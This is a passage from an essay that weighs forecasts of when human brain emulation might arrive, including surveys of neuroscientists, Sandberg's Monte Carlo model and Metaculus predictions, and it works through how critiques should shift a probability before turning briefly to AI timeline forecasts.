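These forecasts are also hard to reconcile with other answers in the same survey. The median estimate was a 40% chance that a preserved brain could, even in theory, yield an emulation with the original animal's memories, or 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's cells while it was alive. Yet the median forecast gave a 90% chance of a human emulation by 2200, and an emulation can't be more likely to be built than it is to be possible. A generic emulation might be easier than one with a particular animal's memories, and the medians may come from different people. But some respondents probably assumed that emulation was possible when they answered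 the question about dates.

The low response rates are another reason for caution, because people interested in brain preservation may have been more likely to finish the survey. Mentioning only the neuroscience of memory in the invitation and paying participants $20 to $75 reduced this risk, but about a quarter of those who started dropped out. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports preserving people in the hope of reviving them later. The engram researchers, who know the most about the subject, gave a median of 30% for decoding memories from a preserved brain, compared with 50% for the conference group, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance.

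The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists do not regard emulation as absurd, since only about a tenth of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10%. The survey is weak evidence about when emulation might be achieved, because hardly any respondents have tried to build one.

### A survey about the word "representation"

Neuroscientists are no surer about what counts as a representation, one of the main terms in the dispute. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short accounts of how a brain responds to something, and tested whether they would call the response a representation or prefer one of five other descriptions. The scientists were generally not confident either way. Favela and Machery conclude that brain scientists should reform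 the concept or give it up.

In a commentary with the same title, Richmond (2023) calls the experiments revealing but thinks this conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. He has a point, since biologists have argued for a century about what counts as a species and still discover new ones. Researchers studying the fly's compass could likewise show what the patch of activity does without agreeing on what to call it.

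The result is a problem for anyone who treats the question of whether brains have representations as settled, including Epstein, who says they have none. It has little bearing on the forecast dates, because an engineer who copies a circuit has to reproduce its states but doesn't have to decide which of them are representations.

### Current dates for emulating a human

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) is the most explicit attempt to calculate when brain emulation will arrive. Sandberg's program simulated 100,000 futures, randomly varying how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computers improve, and how long scanning and neuroscience take. In each future, emulation arrives once the computers, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Half of the successful futures had an emulation before 2064. Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely his own guesses,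 and one of them now looks doubtful. Computers were the last to be ready in 56% of his futures, whereas Schons thinks a lack of biological data is holding the field back.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median prediction from 173 people was November 2073, according to the page for *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016). Schons gives the earliest date, the late 2040s, but calls it optimistic and says it could be 20 to 50 years later.

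| Forecast | Central date for a human | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2064, if it ever happens | 2053 to 2080 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 |
| Metaculus | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
| Schons | Late 2040s at best | 20 to 50 years later |

The ranges are not directly comparable, because Sandberg's covers the middle half of his forecast futures in which emulation succeeds, while the survey's runs from 10% to 90% confidence. Still, every central date is in the 2040s or later. In 2000 Kurzweil imagined a working copy of his own brain in 2035, which now looks unachievable. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people rather than copy one person.

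His date also depends on prices falling. He allows tens of billions of dollars for the first human emulation, but his own extrapolation puts the wiring map alone at about a hundred billion. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as people expect, because much of the work is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions that take a fixed time.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, probably a young zebrafish's or a fruit fly's, within three to eight years, or by about 2034. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) similarly says that such models could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The surveyed neuroscientists did not expect even a worm emulation until 2045. The gap may be partly because worms move so much that nobody has recorded all of a worm's neurons while it crawls.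 If 2034 passes with no convincing emulation of a fly or fish, Schons's date for humans will deserve much less weight.

### How a critique changes a forecast

A critic can lower a forecast by arguing that something is impossible or that it will be slow. These arguments affect the forecast differently, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

Suppose a forecaster takes the extraction assumption for granted and gives a 50% chance that researchers will find the brain's algorithms for planning by 2060. She then reads Epstein and decides there is a 20% chance that extraction is impossible in principle. Her forecast should drop to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, because extraction has to be possible and also happen in time. If her original 50% already allowed for this doubt, she should not lower it.

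Now suppose Jonas and Kording instead convince her that neuroscientists' methods are weak, so she expects everything to take twenty years longer. Her probability for 2060 becomes the one she used to give for 2040, say 15%.

| Invented forecast | By 2060 | By 2080 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubts | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 20% chance that it is impossible | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Twenty years slower | 15% | 50% | 75% |
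| Both | 12% | 40% | 60% |

The doubt about whether reverse-engineering the brain is possible in principle lowers every probability by a fifth, so her forecast can never exceed 80%, however distant the date. The delay lowers the 2060 forecast far more, but its effect shrinks for later dates. For someone who cares about the next few decades, slow methods are therefore a bigger concern than the modest chance that Epstein is right.

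A missed deadline should also make her more doubtful that extraction is possible, though often only slightly. If nobody has succeeded by 2060, two of her original possibilities remain: a 20% chance that extraction was always impossible and a 40% chance that it is possible but late. The probability that it is impossible therefore rises from 20% to 20/60, or 33%. But if she had given the deadline only a 5% chance even supposing that extraction is possible, the same failure would raise her doubt only to about 21%. Scientists who considered Markram's deadline far-fetched likewise learned very little about the nature of the brain when he missed it.

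Sandberg calculated his median date of 2064 for brain emulation after leaving out the fifth of futures in his model in which computers never became powerful enough. Including them lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. He also says that there will be no emulation if brains are not computable, but that this possibility does not change the date if emulation is feasible. He did not estimate its probability, but a reader who puts it at 20% would lower the chance of an emulation by 2064 to 32%.

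### Forecasts based on the progress of AI itself

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast compares AI with humans only on performance and makes no use of the brain's computing power. The group explained in 2025 that asking how much computation a brain needs used to be reasonable, but that AI's test results are now better evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They also extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over, and how much faster researchers say AI makes them.
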